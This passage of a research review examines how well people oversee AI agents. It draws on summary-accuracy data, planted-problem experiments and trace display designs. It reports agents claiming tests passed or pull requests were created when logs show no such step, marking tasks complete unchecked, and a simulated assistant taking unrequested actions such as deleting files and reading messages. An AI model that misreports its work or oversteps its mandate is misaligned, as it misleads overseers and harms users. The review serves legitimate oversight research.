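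The second measure, recoverability, tests how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the summary alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They compared the number of actions of each type with the real log, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r+n}$$

Here *m* is the number of matching actions, *r* is the number in the reconstruction and *n* is the number in the log. A perfect match scores 1. The finding that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log is based on the average score of 0.202.

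This score also depends heavily on length. If the model lists four actions, all correct, and the log contains 59, the score is 8/63, or about 0.13. The median score was 0.14. Human readers might do somewhat better, because they know the project and can guess that an agent read a file before editing it, whereas the researchers had told the model not to add such guesses.

Neither measure shows whether the summary is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure that by having a model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. To check the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on only 56% of the claims. The model classified 67% as supported, compared with only 36% in the hand check. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect,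 was 0.185.

The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The failed check matters less for the results on omission. The same model helped match claims to actions, but its errors favored the agent, so it probably made the summaries look more complete than they were.

Some of the claims they judged by hand show what a user could miss:

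| Claim in the agent summary | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| Changes uploaded to the shared copy of the code | Edits and a status check, but no upload |
| Pull request created | Inspection of an automated check, but no new pull request |
| Review comment posted | One command that posts the comment |

The log supported only the last of the four claims. The other three could still be true, since the developer could have run the tests or uploaded the changes herself, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell which claim the log supports.

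Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, found a similar gap in 45 working sessions with coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but 186 (57.8%) of them had no test or other check in between. Much of that code may have worked anyway. Clearly misleading summaries seem to be rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts for agents that overstated their success. Baumann and colleagues report that it found this in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

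Comparing an agent's summary with its original plan may not reveal that the agent departed from the plan. In the 2,327 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the plan, the log and the summary, the summary tended to resemble the plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it. The correlation was 0.55, although the measure is coarse because most summaries make few claims. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked an agent's work against its plan. If they rely on the summary for this, they may miss such departures.

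A summary can be useful without listing every action. Suppose the traveller's agent performed 320 actions, including the 310 archive operations. If it reported only "I booked your flight and archived your newsletters", that summary might match two of them, for an omission score of 99.4%. If the agent added that it had also archived a message from her landlord, the score would fall only to 99.1%, but she would know which message to retrieve.

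## Experiments that plant a problem and count who notices

To find out how many problems people let through, which usage data can't show, researchers can plant some themselves. They put a fault into a record, show the record to a group of people and calculate the catch rate:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{planted problems that people stop or report}}{\text{all planted problems}}$$

Planting a problem in a record and counting who notices is the most direct test of whether people read it. Someone who agrees to a contract that takes away her first-born child, for example, probably hasn't read it. Researchers can also give everyone the same problem, so one group can't have a higher catch rate just because its problems were easier to find.

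A catch rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many harmless items people reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every planted problem. Researchers also often make problems far more common than in ordinary use so that they have enough to count. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so these catch rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

### A social network that asked for a child

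The best-known experiment of this kind, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), they were communication students who thought their university was evaluating a new site. The researchers adapted NameDrop's policies from those of real sites such as LinkedIn and added two clauses to the terms of service. One let the company share any data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency, and warned that this could affect a user's chances of getting a job, a loan or a university place. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. If they had no children yet, NameDrop could enforce the clause until 2050.

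Students could join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although it takes about half an hour to read. Nobody could skip the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half left within 14 seconds, enough time to read about 60 words. 93% accepted the terms.

When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked about concerns, nine students mentioned the first-born child and 11 mentioned data sharing. The researchers concluded that 98% had missed the clauses. But some students may have noticed the child clause and not mentioned it because they took it for a joke. The students who refused the terms, about 38 of them, had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted, so some of them may also have noticed a clause and not written about it. The reading times are stronger evidence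 that most students didn't read the terms, because 86% spent less than a minute on a text that nobody could read that quickly.

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, this time with terms that demanded a kidney. The results were similar, with 77.6% skipping the privacy policy and half spending less than 32 seconds on the terms. Only four people mentioned the kidney, although 83 refused the terms. Those who refused had spent no longer reading than those who accepted, so most of them probably had other reasons. Of the 37 people who kept the terms open for at least five minutes, at least 33 didn't mention the kidney.

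The same participants said they had spent about 16 minutes reading the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they signed up. Those who opened NameDrop's policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. Surveys of reading habits could not reveal an exaggeration this large.

NameDrop users had little to lose, because the invitation to the second experiment told them they could delete their account after the review. They also wanted to get past the policies. In a submission with the same title to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) argues that shorter and clearer policies wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because people see policies as a burden on the way to what they came for. An agent's log, by contrast, doesn't hold anyone up, so people can ignore it without clicking "agree".

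### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

A permission prompt is far shorter than a contract and covers a single action. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an experiment with 1,053 testers it had hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

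The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
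| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the reviewer had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six (5%) of those it missed. Six is too few to show that people are especially bad at catching what the reviewer misses, but there is no sign that they compensate for its misses.

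Testers were also less likely to catch the planted command after seeing more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits with habituation, although the decline took a single session, while Vance and colleagues followed their students for three weeks. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have included more of them. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command.

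The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. They weren't working on their own code and could reasonably assume the test environment was expendable. A developer whose agent can reach a live customer database has much more reason to read. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, unlike many real mistakes.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing its own product. It gave no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in the same sessions, and a reviewer could reach 89% by blocking too much. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands in this kind of setting, but it doesn't establish 13.6% as the catch rate for developers in general.

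People seem to do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. They caught about two thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays. The commands and players differed from those in Anthropic's test, and the game's author admits that several prompts were ambiguous without more context. Still, the large gap suggests that Anthropic's testers missed so many commands mainly because they weren't paying attention, rather than because they couldn't recognise the danger.

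### An assistant that does more than it should

The traveller in the Lisbon example isn't a programmer, and her agent is more likely to buy something unnecessary than to run a dangerous command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like her: 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They were paid $10 and spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant that sorted out their inbox and calendar, arranged their travel to the airport and finished their trip plans.

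The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. Participants used one of three permission systems:

- **One-by-one approval** (34 people) asked them to allow or deny every action.
- **Automated review** (44 people) let a model allow eight actions and pass ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested.
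- **Standing rules** (35 people) let them decide in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete something and access private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

Standing rules, which can reduce repeated prompts, gave the weakest protection. People who approved actions one by one blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% under standing rules. After adjustment for the order and type of action, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than one-by-one approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

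Participants who approved actions one by one let through 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't refusing everything and could usually tell required actions from the rest. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is enough to read a one-line description.

The rules failed mainly because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

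People with standing rules were also more likely to approve the same action when a prompt appeared:

| Unrequested action | Approved, one by one | Approved, automated review | Approved, standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
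| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about her messages, so the people who did get one were probably more permissive. But this can't explain why standing rules blocked less overall, because the 39.6% includes everything a "never" rule stopped. Yan can't identify the cause. People with standing rules may assume the rules will protect them and look less closely at what still reaches them, but nobody asked the participants why.

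Uneven recruitment doesn't seem to explain the result either. Yan first assigned participants at random, then added people only to the standing-rules group. Among the randomly assigned participants, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less than one-by-one approval, although only 16 of these participants had used standing rules.

Before the task, participants said which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an unrequested action of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, such as the low price of the insurance. Participants also felt equally in control under all three systems, even though the systems protected them to different degrees.

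One weakness of Yan's experiment is that people may want an action they didn't request, a problem the clause about the first-born child largely avoids. Someone who reads a prompt about $12 travel insurance and thinks it sounds sensible has paid attention, but Yan counts her approval as a failure to block overreach. The clearest example is the call to the airport, which almost everyone allowed. Excluding that call, people who approved actions one by one blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. The experiment also put no real money or data at risk, so participants lost no money by approving a $25 lounge pass.

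### The list of what the assistant had done

Yan's experiment ended with a test that is closer to reading an agent's log than anything else in these studies. Participants saw a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". All 113 completed this review, but Yan doesn't report their answers.

The answers would help to show whether people approved actions because they weren't paying attention or because they wanted them. If someone approved the lounge pass and minutes later marked it "Not what I wanted", the list helped them notice something they had missed at the prompt. If most people marked it "Fine with it", they probably wanted the pass, and the blocking rates make their supervision look worse than it was. Answers about the 15 actions that ran automatically under "allow" rules would be especially informative, because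 nobody had judged those actions individually beforehand.

Participants might miss unwanted actions in a real log even if they recognised every one on the list. The list had at most 18 short entries about events of the past few minutes, and participants were asked to judge each one. The traveller's log has more than 300 entries, and she has to decide whether to open it. The review also didn't test whether anyone would act in time, since participants couldn't reverse the actions on the list.

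### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues planted problems in finished work instead of in requests for permission. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible defect in two others, where the automatic tests failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

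Participants caught 39% of the silent defects (28 of 71). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed, and their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

To find out where the checking went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each task from their messages, tests and edits. One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions wouldn't reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, see that the total wasn't zero, and understand why. The 71 cases progressed as follows:

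| Step that participants reached | Cases | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, for a total of 28. Participants most often failed by checking the work without checking anything relevant to the defect. In 23 cases, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work in general. One explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". In five other cases, a result on the screen revealed the defect, but participants didn't realise what it meant.

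The researchers also tracked where participants looked, using smart glasses, and took readings from a smartwatch. Neither reliably predicted when someone would miss a defect. Participants who fixed a defect looked at fewer points per minute on average, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measures didn't differ between those who fixed a defect and those who missed it.

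Time on task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A program that counts clicks and keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful readers as inactive. Longer times don't necessarily result from better reading, though, because someone who finds a defect also needs time to fix it.

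The tasks were much smaller than most real programming work, and the researchers chose the defects. Participants fixed the code that ignored refunds in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 caught the code that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. A different set of defects could easily have produced an overall catch rate well above or below 39%. Without the hardest task, the rate would have been 46%, and without the easiest, 32%.

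### What raises and lowers the catch rate

How easy a fault is to see seems to matter most. Catch rates for silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, although everyone could use the same tools. Participants had to deal with visible defects even if they hadn't been reading carefully, because they couldn't finish until the tests passed. When Yan's participants had to approve each action individually, they refused 79% of the public posts but only 12% of the calls to the airport.

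A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while, but the evidence from Dissanayake and colleagues is limited. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%), so any benefit probably fades quickly.

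Repetition had opposite effects in two of the experiments. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer commands after 50 prompts, while the programmers caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had performed. One programmer, who had failed a task despite feeling confident, suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions". Feedback is a plausible explanation for the improvement, though the programmers may also have become used to the tasks. Mackworth had already found that feedback helped people keep watch. An agent's user rarely learns which of her past approvals were mistakes.

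Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often they used AI agents made no difference, so practice at delegating work to agents doesn't seem to be enough to make people better at checking it. Expertise can't explain the differences between the experiments, since people without software backgrounds blocked 60% of overreach with one-by-one approval, while Anthropic's professional testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands.

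None of the four experiments put anything valuable at risk or compared high stakes with low ones. A programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he would check more in serious work. This is believable and fits what experienced developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. Real stakes would probably raise the catch rate, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much. Being in a study probably also raises the catch rate somewhat, since participants may pay more attention than they would alone at home.

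People's own impressions are generally a poor guide to whether they have missed an error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was correct, often because its steps seemed reasonable. The study of programmers found a partial exception, in that participants were more likely to have found the defect when they felt they had checked more thoroughly than usual. If a tool asks users how carefully they checked, comparing each answer with that person's earlier ones could therefore help indicate whether they missed something.

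### Why the figures can't be averaged

It is tempting to combine the results into a single estimate of how many problems people notice. The catch rates are easy to put side by side, but they measure different things:

| Experiment | Planted problem | How people could catch it | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, students | Two clauses in a long contract | Mention a clause when asked about concerns | About 2% |
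| Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | Refuse it | 13.6% |
| Yan, one-by-one approval | 7 of 18 actions | Refuse them | 59.6% |
| Yan, standing rules | 7 of 18 actions | Refuse them or forbid them in advance | 39.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in two of six tasks | Find and fix it | 39% |

A student who noticed the child clause but didn't mention it counts as having missed it, and so does a programmer who recognised a defect but couldn't fix it. But in Yan's experiment, someone who refused every purchase on principle counts as having caught the lounge pass, even if she never read what it was. The NameDrop, Anthropic, one-by-one and silent-defect figures average about 29%, but that average isn't the rate for any particular reader or record.

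Problems were also much more common in some experiments than in others. Yan's participants encountered an unrequested action in more than a third of cases, and the programmers encountered some kind of defect in two thirds of their tasks. Anyone who noticed a few would have reason to look for more, unlike the owner of a good agent, who might see one problem in 200 sessions.

False alarms are also more of a nuisance when problems are rare. Yan's one-by-one group refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If only one action in 100 were unrequested and people kept refusing at the same rates, they would refuse about ten required actions for every unrequested one. Many users would probably respond by refusing less often, and so catch fewer problems.

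All four experiments put the planted problem in front of people. The students had to pass through the terms of service, the testers and Yan's participants had to answer prompts, and the programmers had the code open in an editor. People usually have to look for an activity log to see it, so even a high catch rate would apply only to the logs people open.

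## Experiments that change how the record is presented

Someone who opens a record may still miss a problem because the record is long, badly organised or written for engineers. If so, a better display should help people catch more problems, at least if they look. Researchers have tested different displays of privacy policies since at least 2009, and in 2026 several small studies tested displays of AI agents' traces.

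### A nutrition label for privacy policies

Patrick Gage Kelley and three colleagues modelled their privacy label on the nutrition label on food packages. The privacy label is a table with a fixed layout and four standard symbols, so a given fact is in the same place in every company's policy. They reported an online test of it in 2009 and summarised the results in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2021). In the test, 764 people recruited online each answered 15 questions about policies in one of five formats. Three were standardised: the full table, a shorter table and a short text. The other two were an ordinary full-length policy and a layered policy, which puts a short summary above the full text.

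People with a standardised format answered more questions correctly than people with the full text, and they were 26% to 32% faster on average. People with the short text also did well, so Kelley and colleagues credit the fixed wording and order more than the table. Comparing two policies remained difficult. On questions about a single policy, participants in every group felt confident that they had understood it, including those with the full text, who got more answers wrong.

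Shortening a policy without standardising it seems to work less well. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested 749 internet users and found that none of the policy formats let them reliably understand what companies did with their data. People answered questions faster but less accurately with layered policies, and policies with better readability scores didn't lead to better answers.

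Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, suggests why layered formats cause problems. She had helped design the privacy label, and in her team's tests people couldn't tell when they needed to click through to the full policy for something the top layer left out. An agent summary on top of a trace has the same weakness.

A short version can also mislead. Cranor describes a compact code in which websites could declare their privacy practices to a browser. The code could not separate different kinds of data, so a site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private had to declare that it shared both.

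### Simpler notices, same behaviour

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether simpler notices also change what people do. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the experiment. Respondents took an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. They saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language. Another followed none, and the rest fell in between. A control group saw a blank screen.

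The policy was alarming. In the clearest version, the researchers said they would sell respondents' answers, give them to insurance companies and not store them securely. Yet the recommended practices had little or no effect on how well people understood the policy, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, as were people who had seen only the blank screen.

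Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure doesn't work, so he and Chilton had a stake in the result. They circulated a draft before collecting any data, which made it harder to change the question to fit the results.

### How both results can hold

Kelley and colleagues paid people to answer questions about a policy, so their participants had a reason to look and knew what they were looking for. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to fill in a survey and had little reason to read the notice. A better format can help people who read but make almost no difference overall if few do.

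Suppose that 5% of people pay attention to a notice, and that a better format raises the share of those readers who understand it from 60% to 90%. The share of all recipients who understand it then rises from 3% to 4.5%. The same improvement could therefore look large in one experiment and go undetected in the other.

The two teams also made different kinds of changes. The label puts each fact in a fixed place, which should help people more as they see more labels. The recommended practices mostly improve the writing of a single notice, and each respondent saw only one notice.

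Even close reading may not be enough, because people interpret a text in light of what they already believe. The University of Chicago Law School page also describes an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler in which 1,441 Americans read excerpts, some vague and some explicit, from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. There was evidence that participants read the excerpts closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference to whether they thought they had agreed to the practices described.

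The pattern is similar for food labels. According to Cranor, studies of the American law that made them compulsory found mostly small effects, but people on a diet can find the labels particularly useful. Dieters already have a question when they read the label, as the traveller does when she opens her log after her landlord has phoned.

### A trace that a user read and believed

An agent's trace can be tiring to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a better way to present one. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

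They began by watching people use the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at the same time and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Many results were still wrong at the end:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

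In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant read the false line, understood it and believed it. The participant needed to compare the trace with the cart to catch the error, and a clearer layout would only have made the false line easier to find.

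Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The aquarium task shows how a trace can look correct and still lead to a wrong answer. Participants asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The saving is

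$$S = 4(2a + y + t) - m$$

where *a* is the price of an adult ticket, *y* and *t* are the prices for the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and *m* is the cost of the passes. Suppose the passes cost $250 and the two-year-old gets in free. With invented ticket prices, the answer depends on which prices the agent uses:

| Prices used | Adult | Five-year-old | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prices | $35 | $25 | $130 |
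| A guess at the child's price | $35 | $15 | $90 |
| Discount for local residents | $30 | $20 | $70 |
| Weekend prices | $41 | $31 | $202 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, so someone who checks the sums will find nothing wrong. In six of the real attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

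Some of the disagreement had no single solution. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who realised this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The user has to choose, but she can do so only if she learns that the agent has already chosen a price for her.

### Flowchart, citations or a list of assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart that showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The second was a short text explaining the answer, with citations that linked to the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, these could include the assumption that the family doesn't qualify for the residents' price.

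Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. For each display they saw two wrong answers and one right one:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

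The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the gap between the flowchart and the list is only six judgements. Each display had its own tasks, and some were probably easier to judge. One wrong answer shown with the list was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York had fitness classes before 7 a.m., which anyone who knows Manhattan might doubt. One shown with the flowchart was a link to a version of the dog genome, which few people could judge just by looking at it.

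Scoring also differed between displays: participants could answer that they had too little information, and this counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each other display. The ranking is therefore a reason to test the list further, but it doesn't measure how much the list helps.

Participants' comments about their mistakes are more convincing. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's method. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows the method and leaves out the details. In the aquarium task, it would show the agent looking up ticket prices, multiplying by four and subtracting the cost of the passes. Those steps are sensible, but the first box wouldn't show that the agent had guessed the child's price.

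Because the list of requirements left out the agent's method altogether, participants using it sometimes lost track of how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who answered a separate question about checking ranked it the most useful for that.

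### Faster checking and false confidence

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display.

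That small gain didn't come from catching more errors. The published percentages and average ratings fit only one set of counts:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 of 7 | 4.82 of 7 |
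| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 of 7 | 4.71 of 7 |

Participants caught 54% of the wrong answers with either display. With the new one, they found errors about 40 seconds sooner and had two fewer false alarms, but they felt more confident about the wrong answers they missed.

The researchers express these differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values and makes a small correction for sample size. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, the spread was about 1.34 points and the correction factor about 0.96:

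$$g \approx 0.96 \times \frac{4.82 - 3.64}{1.34} \approx 0.85$$

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. But with so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

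The interval for accuracy is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster checking could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero, and it may be too narrow because it was calculated as if the 22 judgements were independent, when they came from at most 12 people. Someone should repeat the study with more participants before anyone bases a product on it.

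Still, the pattern is worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident (by 1.4 points) in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. That doubt is useful because it may prompt a user to check, for example, a booking against the invitation before travelling. With the new display the difference vanished, so users' confidence no longer gave any hint that an answer was wrong.

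The green ticks may be part of the cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. An unsupported claim from deep in a long trace then appeared as a tick at the top of a list. One participant complained that the display "just seems like it's 100% confident". Ticks from an independent check might deserve more trust, but this study didn't include any.

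People also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Many went over the calculations or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, but missed a mistake elsewhere. After confirming several things, it is natural to feel that the answer has been checked, even if none of those things was in doubt.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves. That works equally well with any display, so it may have hidden a real advantage of the new one. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so they would depend more on the display there.

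### Looking up a fact and noticing a fault

Better displays produce larger gains when researchers ask people about particular facts. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, built an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timing. Eight people used it to answer 14 or 15 questions about an agent's trace from a machine-learning task, and used an existing dashboard to answer questions about another agent's trace. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93% of answers right with AgentGUI, compared with 80%. A score of only 50% with the dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy.

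Participants answered questions such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced. Zhao and colleagues also told them where in each interface to find the relevant information. This was a fair way to compare two interfaces that participants had known for only five minutes, but it removed most of the difficulty of oversight.

A reader who is given a question knows what to look for, has reason to think the answer is there, and can stop once she finds it. If someone asked the traveller whether her meeting had moved, she would search her inbox and know within a minute. But nobody asks her, so to notice the mistake in the trace she must think of the question herself and then look outside the trace, because the agent never opened the message with the new date.

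The chance of noticing a fault is therefore roughly

$$P(\text{notice}) = P(\text{ask the right question}) \times P(\text{find the answer} \mid \text{ask})$$

AgentGUI improves the last term, the user's success at finding answers. If a user thinks of the right question one time in five, raising that success from 80% to 93% raises her chance of noticing the fault from 16% to just under 19%. The programmers who missed silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly failed at the earlier step of thinking of the right question. They checked the code in ways that could not have revealed the defect.

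Listing an agent's assumptions can also help readers notice errors they might never have thought to look for. A family from Seattle, for example, would know at once that "Assumed that you live outside Washington State" is false. This is the best argument for listing assumptions, despite the disappointing catch rate. But someone has to know which assumptions to list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, but an agent that never considers that a meeting might have moved is unlikely to report assuming that it hadn't.

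Software can do some of the searching. AgentGUI includes an automated manager, a model that turns a task into criteria and searches the agent's files for evidence that each was met. In a test that required 15 files, one such audit raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scorer only checked whether the files existed, though. The task had also specified the files in advance, so the manager, like the participants, had a known target to search for.

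### Taking part instead of reviewing afterwards

All these displays show work an agent has already done. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that seeing the work only then is too late. Their agent, PISTA, works in Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause the user sees what the agent did and why, and can ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative without losing the original.

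PISTA also shows changes compactly. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and its explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. The traveller's 310 archived messages could appear as one rule, such as "archive everything with an unsubscribe link". She might then realise that her landlord's notices have such a link, which she would be unlikely to work out from 310 separate entries.

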